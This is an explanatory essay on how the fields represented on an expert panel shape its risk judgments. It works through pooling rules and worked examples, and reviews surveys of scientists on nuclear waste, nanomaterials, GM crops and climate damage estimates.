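# How the Disciplines Represented on an Expert Panel Affect Its Conclusions About Technological Risk

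## How a panel's membership can change its conclusion

An expert panel is a group of specialists who give a joint or combined judgment on a question. Governments and other organisations convene panels when a decision depends on the science and the published studies do not settle the matter. Public health has long used panels to review the literature, judge its quality and interpret it for policy, as *IARC Monographs* (2015) describes in an account of forty years of cancer evaluations. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people, from more than 2,600 applicants, to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations lists an interdisciplinary perspective among the selection criteria, and the members' backgrounds range from core technical work to ethics and policy. In July the panel warned in a preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace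 with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Nobody convened a second panel with a different mix of fields, so we cannot check whether the warning depended on the panel's membership.

A panel's disciplinary composition, meaning the fields its members come from and their proportions, can change its conclusion in three ways. Members from different fields may start with different estimates; a difference between two fields' average judgments on the same question is called a field effect. The method of combining the estimates may then give more weight to the field with more members. If members talk before they answer, the mix of fields also affects which arguments and studies come up. One of these can affect a panel without the others. For instance, two fields might give identical first answers, but the panel could still reach a different conclusion because one member knew of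 an unpublished result.

### Asking experts for numbers

Some panels debate until they agree on a text, while others use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts, usually with uncertainty ranges. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* illustrates the procedure with a drive to the airport. An interviewer asks a colleague for the longest time he would expect the drive to take. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers an hour-long trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his answer to 65 minutes. The interviewer next asks for the shortest time, then for the probabilities of times in between. The best estimate comes last because people who start from one value tend to stay too close to it.

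These panels are small. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) reports practitioners' advice to include at least six experts, and their view that the benefit of adding more falls beyond twelve. A World Health Organization study of food poisoning, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, puts the best size at 8 to 15. These figures are not like the sample size of a poll, since Morgan chooses experts to include every major perspective in the field, whatever its share of the profession.

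Panels often average their members' answers, which gives one ecologist on a panel of ten a tenth of the weight. But the organiser may have invited the ecologist only to make sure someone presented the ecological view, without deciding that ecology deserved that weight.

### Nine engineers and one ecologist

A pooling rule combines several estimates into one. The mean and the median are familiar examples. A third rule, the average of log odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), averages the logarithms of those odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

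Suppose nine engineers put the risk of some accident at 1% and one ecologist puts it at 10%. The median is 1%, the mean 1.9% and the average of log odds about 1.3%. Now change the membership and leave every opinion as it was:

| Engineers (1%) and ecologists (10%) | Median | Mean | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 6 and 4 | 1% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 and 5 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
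| 4 and 6 | 10% | 6.4% | 4.1% |

If every engineer on a ten-member panel puts a risk at 1% and every ecologist puts it at 10%, the mean rises by 0.9 points each time an ecologist replaces an engineer. The median stays at 1% for the first four ecologists, then rises to 10% with the next two. Statisticians usually recommend the median because it protects against outliers, but *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) adds that this helps only if the outliers are not on the side of the truth. On a panel with nine members from one discipline and one from the other, the median excludes the second discipline's estimate even if it is the more accurate one.

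The log-odds figures stay closer to the engineers' estimate. With five of each, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as a merit of the rule, since it gives more weight to experts who call something very unlikely. On a panel about a rare disaster, members who see almost no danger therefore have more influence than they would in a plain average.

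Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right pooling rule depends on where the numbers came from. Averaging is correct when one of several rival accounts applies and nobody knows which, and each account should then be weighted by its probability. On that reading, the 1.9% from the nine-to-one panel implies 90% confidence that the engineers' account of the hazard is true. No member stated that level of confidence; it results from engineers holding nine of the ten seats.

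If the members instead hold independent evidence and started from the same prior probability, the correct rule multiplies their odds and divides out the extra copies of the prior odds. Suppose everyone began at 1%. The engineers found nothing that pointed either way and stayed at 1%, while the ecologist saw field data that justified 10%. For one engineer and the ecologist, the combined odds are 1/99 × 1/9 × 99 = 1/9, or 10%. Adding the other eight engineers, who also learned nothing, leaves the result at 10%. The same ten estimates can therefore properly yield 1.9% or 10%, depending on facts about the members' evidence that the estimates don't include.

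Real panels are messier than the situations Tammet and colleagues studied, which were fully specified and had two sources. Hanea and colleagues tried a range of rules on real forecasts about geopolitical events and whether psychology findings would replicate, and most rules were very similar in accuracy. This is more reassuring for everyday forecasting than for rare accidents, where 1% and 10% may lead to different decisions and few outcomes ever occur to score the rules against. Morgan would rather show the range of experts' answers than combine them, because if the experts use very different models of the science, the combined figure may represent nobody's judgment, as with the 1.9%.

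### What talking changes

The effect of discussion is harder to show in a table. The usual safeguard is to have members answer privately, see each other's answers without names, discuss the differences and then answer privately again. Hanea and colleagues call one version the IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) protocol.

In *Expert elicitation on ultrafine particles*, Knol, de Hartog and colleagues (2009) asked four toxicologists, four epidemiologists and four clinicians to judge whether the smallest particles in polluted air harm health independently of larger ones. Members rated the likelihood of each claim, from very low to very high, before and after discussion. Most kept their first rating. Those who changed it usually moved by no more than one step, mostly towards the group's average, and in their written reasons they mentioned new arguments or a clearer shared reading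 of the question.

On deaths from short-term exposure, panel members who gave higher ratings cited unpublished work from London, while those who gave lower ratings cited unpublished data from Rome and Aberdeen. One of the epidemiologists worked for the Rome health authority. An equally good panel with different members might not have had those data. The clinicians were also especially sceptical that particles passing into the blood disturb the heart's rhythm through the nervous system.

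Knol and colleagues found little difference between the three fields' ratings, and rightly added that twelve people are too few to say more. They compared their results with those of an American panel on larger particles, where ten of twelve members rated the likelihood of a causal link with mortality as very high. In their own panel, only four of twelve rated it above medium for long-term exposure. They name panel composition as one possible reason, but there were also more studies on larger particles, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

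### How much of the disagreement field explains

The difference between two fields' averages (between-group variation) means little until it is compared with the differences among members of the same field (within-group variation).

If five engineers put a risk at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15%, and five ecologists put it at 3, 4, 6, 10 and 17%, the engineers average 6% and the ecologists 8%. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines eta squared, the standard measure of how much this gap matters, as the sum of squares of the effect divided by the total sum of squares. Each field's average lies one point from the overall average of 7, so the between-group sum of squares is 10 × 1² = 10. Inside each field, the squared distances from the field's own average add up to 130, which makes 260 for both. Field therefore explains 10/270 of the variance, under 4%. In the earlier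 example, where every engineer answered 1% and every ecologist 10%, field explained all of the variance.

With the spread-out answers, the choice of individuals matters more than the choice of field. The two lowest engineers average 1.5% and the two highest 11.5%. But field can still matter when it explains only a small share of the variance, because a larger panel averages out individual differences but not a tendency shared by a whole field. With this much spread, the average of five engineers would typically miss the average of all engineers by about two and a half points, and the average of a hundred by about half a point. A two-point gap between fields would be hard to detect in a panel of ten but clear in a survey of hundreds.

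Shares of variance are also hard to compare across studies, because the total variance depends on the study's design. If a survey recruits only like-minded specialists within each field, there will be little variation within fields, and the same gap between fields will make up a larger share of the total.

### Four reasons why fields might differ

If a survey finds that experts' judgments of risk differ by field, the most obvious explanation is training. Engineers learn to trace how a designed system fails, and ecologists study systems that nobody designed, so the two groups may notice different dangers. If training is the cause, a mixed panel pools different knowledge, and the gap between fields should be narrow among first-year students and widen as they qualify.

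Self-selection could produce the same gap even if training had no effect, because people who already worry about a technology may choose the field that studies its harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were also least concerned about catastrophic risk. Reading the safety literature may raise concern, or concerned people may be more likely to read it, and a single survey cannot show which came first. The same doubt applies to the gap between AI specialists' and superforecasters' answers to the same questions about catastrophe. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Selection can also affect who joins a panel. Knol and colleagues suspected that their nomination procedure had favoured "believers" in the harm of ultrafine particles.

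Confounders are traits that correlate with an expert's field without being part of it, and employer is one of the best documented. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and found that, within this one discipline, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. The industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests as a guide to human health, but they tended to have less when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a 1995 Canadian follow-up by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, linked toxicologists' technical judgments to gender and worldview as well as affiliation.

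Gender also affects comparisons between fields. In a survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) found that women and life scientists both saw greater nuclear risk, and that the two differences added together. Field was therefore associated with perceived risk independently of gender in that survey. But where women are more common in the life sciences, a raw comparison of fields includes part of the gender gap, and only a comparison within each gender removes it.

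Experts from different fields may give different answers because they read the question differently, and this may be the easiest explanation to overlook. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers to the words proposed for cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" ranged over four orders of magnitude. Two members could therefore hold the same belief and choose different answers. Knol and colleagues warn in their guide to elicitation that meanings can differ between disciplines, and the ultrafine particle panel refined its questions during the meeting for this reason. If wording causes a field effect, making the question more precise is a better remedy than changing the panel's membership. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific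 Assessments* requires a well-defined question for every method it covers.

### Concern, probability and policy

Surveys of experts collect at least three kinds of answer under the name of risk. A probability estimates how likely an event is, and in principle it can be checked against what happens. A rating of concern combines that likelihood with how bad the outcome would be and how much the respondent minds it. A policy preference adds a view about what a government should do and who should bear the burden of proof.

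People can agree on the probability of a harm and still disagree about whether to worry about it. Neil and colleagues asked the public about a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million from exposure to a chemical, and 30% would not agree that it was too small to worry about. The question gave the probability, so the disagreement was about worry. *The Psychology of risk* argues that such disagreement arises because the dominant conception treats risk as the chance of injury, damage or loss, while much of social science holds that risk is inherently subjective.

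Policy questions raise the same problem for panels. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covered the chemicals decaBDE and HBCD, some participants made an ethical case for restricting the substances before anyone had proved them toxic. Participants also disagreed about what counts as a policy action. The organisers thought that the combination and type of experts had "most certainly" affected the outcome. But because the discussion involved ethics and definitions as well as evidence, the outcome could have changed without any change in how dangerous a member thought the chemicals were.

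If the organisers of the ten-member panel had asked members how concerned they were, no pooling rule could have turned the answers into a probability. An ecologist might mark 4 on a five-point scale and an engineer 2, but those marks would not correspond to estimates of 10% and 1%. Both might even think the accident has a 1% chance and disagree about whether that is tolerable.

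## Surveys of scientists on nuclear waste, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste management, and more environmental risk in general, than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, and wanted stricter environmental management.

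The last two differences concern ethics and policy, and may have raised the life scientists' risk ratings even if those scientists expected no more accidents than the others did.

The respondents appear to be the same 1,011 people whom Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed by post in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities, for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991). Each belonged to the physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine or engineering section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They used a five-point scale, from "extreme risk" to "no risk", to rate producing nuclear energy, storing the waste temporarily on site, transporting it and storing it permanently. Their answers covered the whole scale, and for permanent storage, 25% marked extreme risk or a lot of risk, while 43% marked slight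 risk or none.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith report differences between fields that are significant at the 5% level, but their survey was large enough for even small differences to be significant. A difference between two groups of respondents reaches that level once group membership explains about 0.4% of the variance. If a quarter of the respondents were life scientists, their average would have to differ from everyone else's by only about an eighth of a point on the five-point scale. The actual difference may have been much larger. For comparison, members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, rated nuclear energy production about one point riskier than the scientists did.

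Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater nuclear risk than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that this association with employer was independent of field. Employer could still explain part of the difference between fields if life scientists more often work at universities.

### From a belief about radiation to a safety standard

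Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked the same people about their scientific beliefs and their policy preferences in order to separate the two. They surveyed 872 staff of four US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group active in nuclear disputes since 1969. All respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate.

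The questions concerned low doses of radiation, for which the data on cancer were inconclusive. On the threshold model, doses below some level do minimal harm. On the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, however low the dose. On the supralinear model, low doses do more harm per unit of radiation than high ones. Respondents chose the model they thought most likely to be correct, and then the one they thought governments should assume when setting safety standards.

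| Group and question | Threshold | Linear | Supralinear | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, most likely correct | 70% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Laboratories, for standards | 28% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| Union members, most likely correct | 48% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| Union members, for standards | 16% | 36% | 36% | 12% |

Excluding "don't know" answers, about half of each group wanted standards to assume a model that predicts more harm than the one they believed, while fewer than 1% wanted standards to assume one that predicts less. Only 35% of all those who thought the threshold model most likely would have based standards on it. An organiser who asked only about standards would therefore have badly misjudged these scientists' views on the biology.

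To find out who made the more cautious choice, Barke and colleagues ran regressions that controlled for gender, age, political outlook, organisation, and attitudes to risk and science. Among the 879 people who believed the threshold model, life scientists had about twice the odds of the baseline group (evidently the physical scientists) of preferring the supralinear model for standards, though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1.1 to 3.6 times based on its standard error. They were no more likely than the baseline group to prefer the linear model. Among the 358 people who believed the linear model, life scientists had about 1.5 times the baseline odds of preferring the supralinear model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engineers had lower odds than the baseline group in all three comparisons, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

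This looks like a small effect of field, in the same direction as the one on nuclear waste. But the regressions take each person's beliefs as given, so they cannot show whether field had already influenced those beliefs. Barke and colleagues also chose two groups they expected to differ, and they caution against generalising to all scientists.

### Developers and regulators of nanotechnology

For a 2007 paper, Powell interviewed 20 scientists about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Most of those who developed the materials saw no new or substantial risk, while most of those who might later study the health effects worried about unforeseen ones.

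Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, tested a similar contrast by surveying 404 American and Canadian experts: 180 scientists and engineers who worked on nanomaterials, 121 health and safety scientists such as toxicologists, and 103 scientists and regulators in government agencies. Only 16% of the nanomaterial scientists and engineers they contacted replied, about half the rate of the other groups. Each person rated the risk to society from 14 uses of nanomaterials and situations involving them, such as computer chips and workplace exposure, on a scale from "almost no risk" to "high risk".

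The three groups ranked the situations in much the same order, but on average developers gave the lowest ratings and regulators the highest. On a combined index with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, developers averaged −0.20, health and safety scientists 0.07 and regulators 0.26. Group membership explained 3.9% of the variance. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen regulator would rate the risk higher than a randomly chosen developer about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. On a panel of ten developers, replacing five with regulators would raise the average by about 0.23, slightly less than the average of ten such people typically varies by chance.

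When Beaudrie and colleagues added gender, education and year of degree to the regression, and then discipline and employer, the gap between developers and regulators shrank until it was no longer significant. Discipline was still a small but significant predictor at that stage, but lost significance once they added beliefs about how new the risks were. They conclude that attitudes within each group explain the differences better than group membership does.

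That conclusion could mislead anyone choosing a panel. Discipline and group largely overlapped in this survey, since 85% of the developers came only from the physical sciences, against 14% of the health and safety scientists and 6% of the regulators. Adding discipline to the regression therefore splits one difference between two overlapping variables. Controlling for beliefs about novelty raises a further problem. If training in toxicology leads people to regard a nanoparticle as a new kind of hazard, holding that belief constant removes part of the training's effect. The same applies to attitudes to imposed risk in the radiation regressions. Replacing developers with regulators on a panel will still bring in the full difference between the two groups, whatever explains it.

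The survey is evidence against the explanation that people who worry more about technology tend to become regulators. The three groups gave similar risk ratings to ten other technologies, including nuclear power and pesticides. Individuals who rated those technologies as riskier also rated nanotechnology as riskier, and this was the strongest predictor in the final model, but it did not distinguish regulators from developers.

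### Genetically modified crops and industry money

In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) found a far wider gap between fields, though in a much smaller sample. They interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists, who ranked 36 statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A factor analysis, which groups people with similar rankings, identified two views that covered most of the sample. One was that genetically modified (GM) crops are useful and carry no risks that conventional crops lack, and the other was that the environmental effects of GM crops are unpredictable. Among the 56 scientists included in the classification, 22 of the 30 molecular biologists held the favourable view, but none of the 13 ecologists did.

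Most of the molecular biologists who held it also had money from the GM industry:

| Funding | Ecologists with the favourable view | Molecular biologists with the favourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 0 of 13 | 7 of 14 |
| Some or all from the GM industry | No such ecologists | 15 of 16 |

The public-only row is the fair comparison of fields, and it still shows a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Among university scientists with public money who did basic research, none of the 11 ecologists and 4 of the 6 molecular biologists held the favourable view. So funding explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. These numbers are very small, though, and we cannot tell from the survey how ecologists with industry money would have answered. Kvakkestad and colleagues could not include the ecologists in a regression with discipline as a variable, because all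 of them held the same view.

The table also cannot show whether funding changes scientists' views or companies recruit scientists who already agree with them, and Kvakkestad and colleagues allow for both. Recruitment may also have shaped the views of the publicly funded group, since all four molecular biologists who studied risk at an independent foundation held the cautious view.

The two camps seldom contradicted each other directly, and to some extent the ecologists and molecular biologists were answering different questions. The cautious scientists agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for the risks to be predictable, while the favourable group agreed most strongly that GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional ones. Each group placed the other's top statement near the middle.

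Later evidence favours the molecular biologists on the second question. Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth (2026), in *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments*, count more than 4,400 official evaluations in over 70 countries since 1994, none of which found a higher risk than from conventional varieties. These evaluations are weaker evidence about the slow and unexpected effects that worried the ecologists. Kvakkestad (2010), in *Institutions and GMOs*, also objected that companies seeking approval wrote the risk assessments themselves.

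### Toxicologists with different employers

Surveys of toxicologists isolate the effect of employer better, because everyone surveyed works in the same field. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1997), a survey of the British Toxicology Society, found that industry toxicologists viewed chemicals more favourably than academic ones did, a gap similar to the one between American toxicologists in industry and their colleagues elsewhere. If a survey compares engineers who mostly work for companies with biologists who mostly work at universities, some of the apparent effect of field will therefore be an effect of employer.

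Toxicologists also disagreed about evidence central to their field. Neil and colleagues found American toxicologists sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. The British respondents disagreed considerably about whether chemicals were toxic after reading technical summaries of animal studies. They were equivocal about how well such studies predict effects in people, yet fairly confident that experts can assess human risks accurately. A panel of only toxicologists could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which ones the organiser invited.

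### Gender and political outlook

Gender accounted for some of the nanotechnology gap. Men made up 89% of the developers but only 60% of the health and safety scientists and 65% of the regulators, and women rated the risks higher. When Beaudrie and colleagues controlled for gender, education and year of degree, the difference between developers and health and safety scientists was no longer statistically significant, and the larger difference between developers and regulators shrank by about a fifth. The gender difference disappeared once they controlled for attitudes to regulation. *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (2017) reports that another survey of nanotechnology scientists, by Corley and colleagues, found women more supportive of regulation, so gender may affect risk ratings through those attitudes.

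Kvakkestad and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on views of GM crops, though a sample of 62 could easily miss one. In the radiation survey, gender also made no significant difference to how scientists' beliefs translated into the standards they preferred. On nuclear waste, however, the 1997 comparison of men and women scientists in Colorado and New Mexico found differences by both gender and field, and the two effects were additive.

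Political outlook did little to predict scientists' views of technological risk in two studies. When Jenkins-Smith and colleagues compared groups in Colorado and New Mexico, ideology was an important predictor of views of nuclear waste among state legislators but not among scientists. Beaudrie and colleagues tried social and political values as a predictor and dropped them because they were not significant. By contrast, Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that some elite groups' concern about new technology was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society.

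In the radiation survey, a liberal-to-conservative scale predicted nothing once the other variables were in the model, even though the laboratory staff were much more conservative than the union members. Egalitarian views did predict a preference for basing standards on the supralinear model. So did opposition to imposing risks on people, at least among those who believed the threshold model. One of the three egalitarian questions was about taxing corporations and the rich more heavily, so the egalitarian index may have absorbed some of the effect of left-right politics.

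The surveys with the most thorough controls, on radiation and nanotechnology, found small differences between fields. The survey on GM crops found the widest gap but was able to control for the least, which is a reason for caution about its result. This does not show that better controls would have erased the gap, because the radiation and nanotechnology surveys also controlled for attitudes that a field may teach.

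### Why a rating is not a probability

A person's rating of one hazard depends partly on how readily that person calls anything risky. To correct for this, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how critical it was for government to reduce the risk of radioactive waste and of six other hazards: saccharin, nuclear energy, downhill skiing, genetic engineering, handguns and coal power. They then subtracted each person's average for the six other hazards from that person's score for waste.

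On the raw scale, Sierra Club members averaged 9.23 and scientists 7.66, a gap of 1.57 that shrank to 0.73 after the correction. The gap between Sierra Club members and the general public fell from 0.78 to 0.03. Most of these raw differences came from how people used the scale, or from how much government action they wanted on everything.

Even the corrected score measures how urgently someone wants government to act, not how likely an accident is. The nanotechnology scale doesn't measure probability either, since "moderate risk to society" specifies no event, date or amount of harm. A chemist might choose that rating with lung damage in factory workers in mind, and a regulator might choose it with river pollution in mind. Averaging the ratings also assumes that the difference between "slight" and "moderate" is the same as the difference between "moderate" and "high".

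The GM crop rankings are even less like probabilities. Each scientist had to put one of the 36 statements in the top position, so a score of 5 means only that the scientist agreed with that statement more than with the other 35. Respondents to the radiation survey did state a belief about the facts when they chose which model was correct, but they did not say how sure they were, so someone 51% confident in the threshold model would have given the same answer as someone 99% confident.

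*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that changing the definition of risk can change which option looks safest or best. The ratings alone cannot show how much life scientists and engineers would still differ if both groups estimated the chance of the same accident over the same period.

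## Elicited estimates of climate damage and energy costs

In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus interviewed experts about how much global warming would cost the world economy, asking for quantities instead of ratings. The nineteen respondents in *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) were ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Nordhaus was one of the nineteen, as Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) note in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, a hostile review of this research.

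The participants considered three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave a best estimate and 10th and 90th percentile estimates of the loss as a percentage of gross world product, the world's total annual economic output. One scientist, who had spent his career studying the dynamics of the atmosphere, refused to give estimates. He marvelled that economists could turn a single global temperature into an estimate of economic loss.

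Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, printed the other eighteen people's answers, with averages for three groups. The natural scientists' average comes from only two people and the environmental economists' from three:

| Group | Best estimates of loss, 3°C by 2090 | Group average, 3°C | Best estimates of loss, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists (2) | 5% and 21% | 13.0% | 15% and 62% |
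| Environmental economists (3) | 1.5%, 1.9% and 16.3% | 6.6% | 4%, 6% and 30% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists (13) | 0% to 3% | 1.5% | 0.8% to 20% |

For 3°C of warming, the natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream group. Field explains about 49% of the variance in these answers, compared with 3.9% in the nanotechnology survey. But this result depends heavily on two people, whose answers of 21% and 16.3% account for 85% of the total variance. If Nordhaus had interviewed only one of the two natural scientists, the gap would have been either threefold or fourteenfold, depending on which one.

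Many accounts of the survey give a larger figure. *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, an article by Steve Keen that Willer (2023) reproduces in *Testimony of Chuck Willer*, reports average losses of 12.3% for natural scientists and 0.4% for economists outside environmental economics, a thirtyfold gap. These can't be averages of the best estimates, because even the eight lowest of the eighteen answers average more than 0.8%. Nordhaus also asked for the probability that warming would cut world output by a quarter or more, and he made the thirtyfold comparison while discussing this "calamitous outcome". The two figures are probably average probabilities of that outcome. If so, the fields disagreed much more about the chance of a catastrophe than about the most likely loss.

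### How to average eighteen answers

The eighteen best estimates for 3°C of warming have a mean of 3.6% and a median of 1.9%. Without the two natural scientists, the mean would fall to 2.4% and the median only to about 1.7%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the mean in its 2014 report, so their estimates raised the published figure by half.

When Nordhaus used the survey to test his own economic model, he instead dropped the three highest and three lowest answers and averaged the rest, which gives about 1.8% for 3°C of warming. Dropping extreme answers is a common precaution against careless or eccentric respondents. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that here it removed every natural scientist who had answered. These two scientists gave two of the three highest answers, and an environmental economist gave the other. Keen and colleagues deduce that all three came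 from climate scientists, but one of the three climate scientists surveyed refused to answer.

### From damage estimates to a carbon tax

Nordhaus's model, called DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), links economic output to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to lost output. It then calculates the emission cuts that give people the most welfare over time, and the carbon tax that would bring those cuts about. The link from warming to lost output is called the damage function. In the original version it was

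loss = 1.33% × (*T*/3)²,

where *T* is the warming in degrees, so 3°C costs 1.33% of output and 6°C costs four times as much. Nordhaus had begun with a loss of 0.25% for the United States, raised it to 1% to allow for effects he could not measure, and raised it again for the world as a whole.

Roughgarden and Schneider fitted a new curve to each group's answers for 3°C and 6°C. The natural scientists' curve was 2.31% × *T*^1.57, which gives a loss of 13% at 3°C. They put this curve into DICE and changed nothing else in the model.

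The original model recommended a tax of about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995, rising to about $22 in 2105. With the natural scientists' curve, the recommended taxes were about six times as high and the emission cuts two to three times as deep. But projected warming by 2105 fell only from 3.2°C to 2.8°C, because deep cuts are expensive in the model. A panel's membership could therefore change the recommended tax much more than the projected temperature.

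The sixfold increase is a reliable result about the model, but it is weak evidence of what natural scientists would recommend because it rests on two people's answers. One of the two may have been Schneider, a climatologist Nordhaus had interviewed.

Roughgarden and Schneider also combined all eighteen people's probability ranges, giving each person equal weight, and ran DICE a thousand times with damage estimates drawn at random from the combined distribution. The average tax for 1995 was $40, almost eight times the original tax, although the average damage at 3°C was only about three times Nordhaus's figure. They attribute two-thirds of the increase in the tax to the model's non-linearity. A very high damage estimate raises the tax far more than a very low one reduces it. The few pessimists on this panel therefore had more influence on the average tax than on the average damage.

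The tax also depends on how much to discount the welfare of future people, an ethical choice separate from the damage estimates. DICE discounts their welfare by 3% a year. With the whole panel's average best estimates, halving that rate increased the emission cuts by more than switching to the panel's high estimates did.

### Economists twenty years later

Policymakers and journalists often portray economists as more conservative than scientists about climate policy, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University. In 2015 its researchers surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 365 of the 1,103 they invited completed the survey (Howard and Sylvan 2016, *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*). Some of the survey's wording came from Nordhaus's questions. The economists' mean estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming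 was 9.2% of world output, and their median was 5%.

Howard and Sylvan (2021), in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, repeated the exercise with 738 economists, 34% of those invited. These economists also expected a loss of about 5% at 3°C. They expected losses of at least 4% in every future scenario, and 6% if warming came faster.

The median economist in 2015 thus gave the same answer as the less pessimistic of Nordhaus's two natural scientists. The 2015 respondents are best compared with Nordhaus's three environmental economists, whose median was 1.9%. Comparing them with the mainstream economists of 1994 would be misleading, because those economists mostly worked on other subjects. Three people are too few to show a trend, but a 1995 survey by Schauer found a median of 2.6% among ten experts for about 2.5°C of warming.

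Self-selection could make the later figures overstate what the profession believes, but it doesn't explain why the same people's opinions would change. Nearly 80% of the 2021 respondents said they had become more concerned over the previous five years. The influence they cited most often was extreme weather that scientists had attributed to climate change, followed by new research. These reasons are self-reported, but they suggest that the field responded to evidence.

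Howard and Sylvan put the 2015 answers into a later version of DICE. The social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more ton, rose more than tenfold in most scenarios. They replaced the discount rate as well as the damage estimates, so the increase is not comparable with Roughgarden and Schneider's sixfold one. Still, it shows that updating economists' views could greatly change the model's policy implications, even without adding natural scientists to the panel.

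### Economists and climate scientists in one survey

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) put the same questions to both groups and contacted far more people than Nordhaus had. He emailed 6,833 researchers identified from highly cited publications on climate change. He asked how likely it was that, without new policies, climate change would reduce world output in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked how fast emissions could grow without creating a real chance of a loss of 20% or more. He used the answers to calculate the benefit of avoiding such a loss and divided it by the emission cuts required, which gave an average cost per ton of carbon dioxide.

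When Pindyck made this calculation separately for each person, the average was $174 for 113 economists and $316 for 220 climate scientists. The economists' estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 averaged 8.6%, and the climate scientists' averaged 12.1%. Both differences are in the same direction as Nordhaus's but much smaller.

Estimates differed far more among individuals than between the two groups. The answers of about a third of all respondents implied a cost below $100, and those of a few implied more than $1,000. The climate scientists also disagreed among themselves more than the economists did.

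The gap depends on the method of calculation too. Pindyck also fitted a single probability curve to all the answers from each group. The economists' cost was lower than the climate scientists' with one type of curve ($149 against $200), almost equal with a second ($262 and $260), and higher with a third ($348 against $270). One reason is probably that these calculations used each group's average discount rate, which was 2.7% for economists and 3.1% for climate scientists, while the individual calculations used 3% for everyone. A lower rate gives future losses more weight.

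Pindyck then restricted the sample in two ways. He kept only people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5, and he removed more of the extreme answers:

| Answers kept | People | Cost per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 90% | 534 | $209 to $295 |
| Middle 90%, confident respondents only | 230 | $108 to $138 |
| Middle 80% | 409 | $147 to $243 |
| Middle 80%, confident respondents only | 212 | $67 to $86 |

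The ranges cover the three types of curve. The two restrictions together cut the cost by about 70%, a bigger change than switching from climate scientists to economists made in the individual calculations. The confident respondents gave about the same most likely loss as everyone else, but they usually gave lower probabilities to extreme losses, which account for most of the cost.

Whether the restrictions improve the estimate depends on whether confident people are better informed, which can't be checked because nobody will know the losses of 2066 for decades. Trimming has the same drawback as in Nordhaus's survey, since it probably removes more people from the group with the more extreme views. Pindyck concludes that the right number is about $80 for someone who gives more weight to economists and to confident respondents and trims the outliers, and about $200 for someone who treats all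 the experts equally. Both are well above the roughly $40 that the US government had been using.

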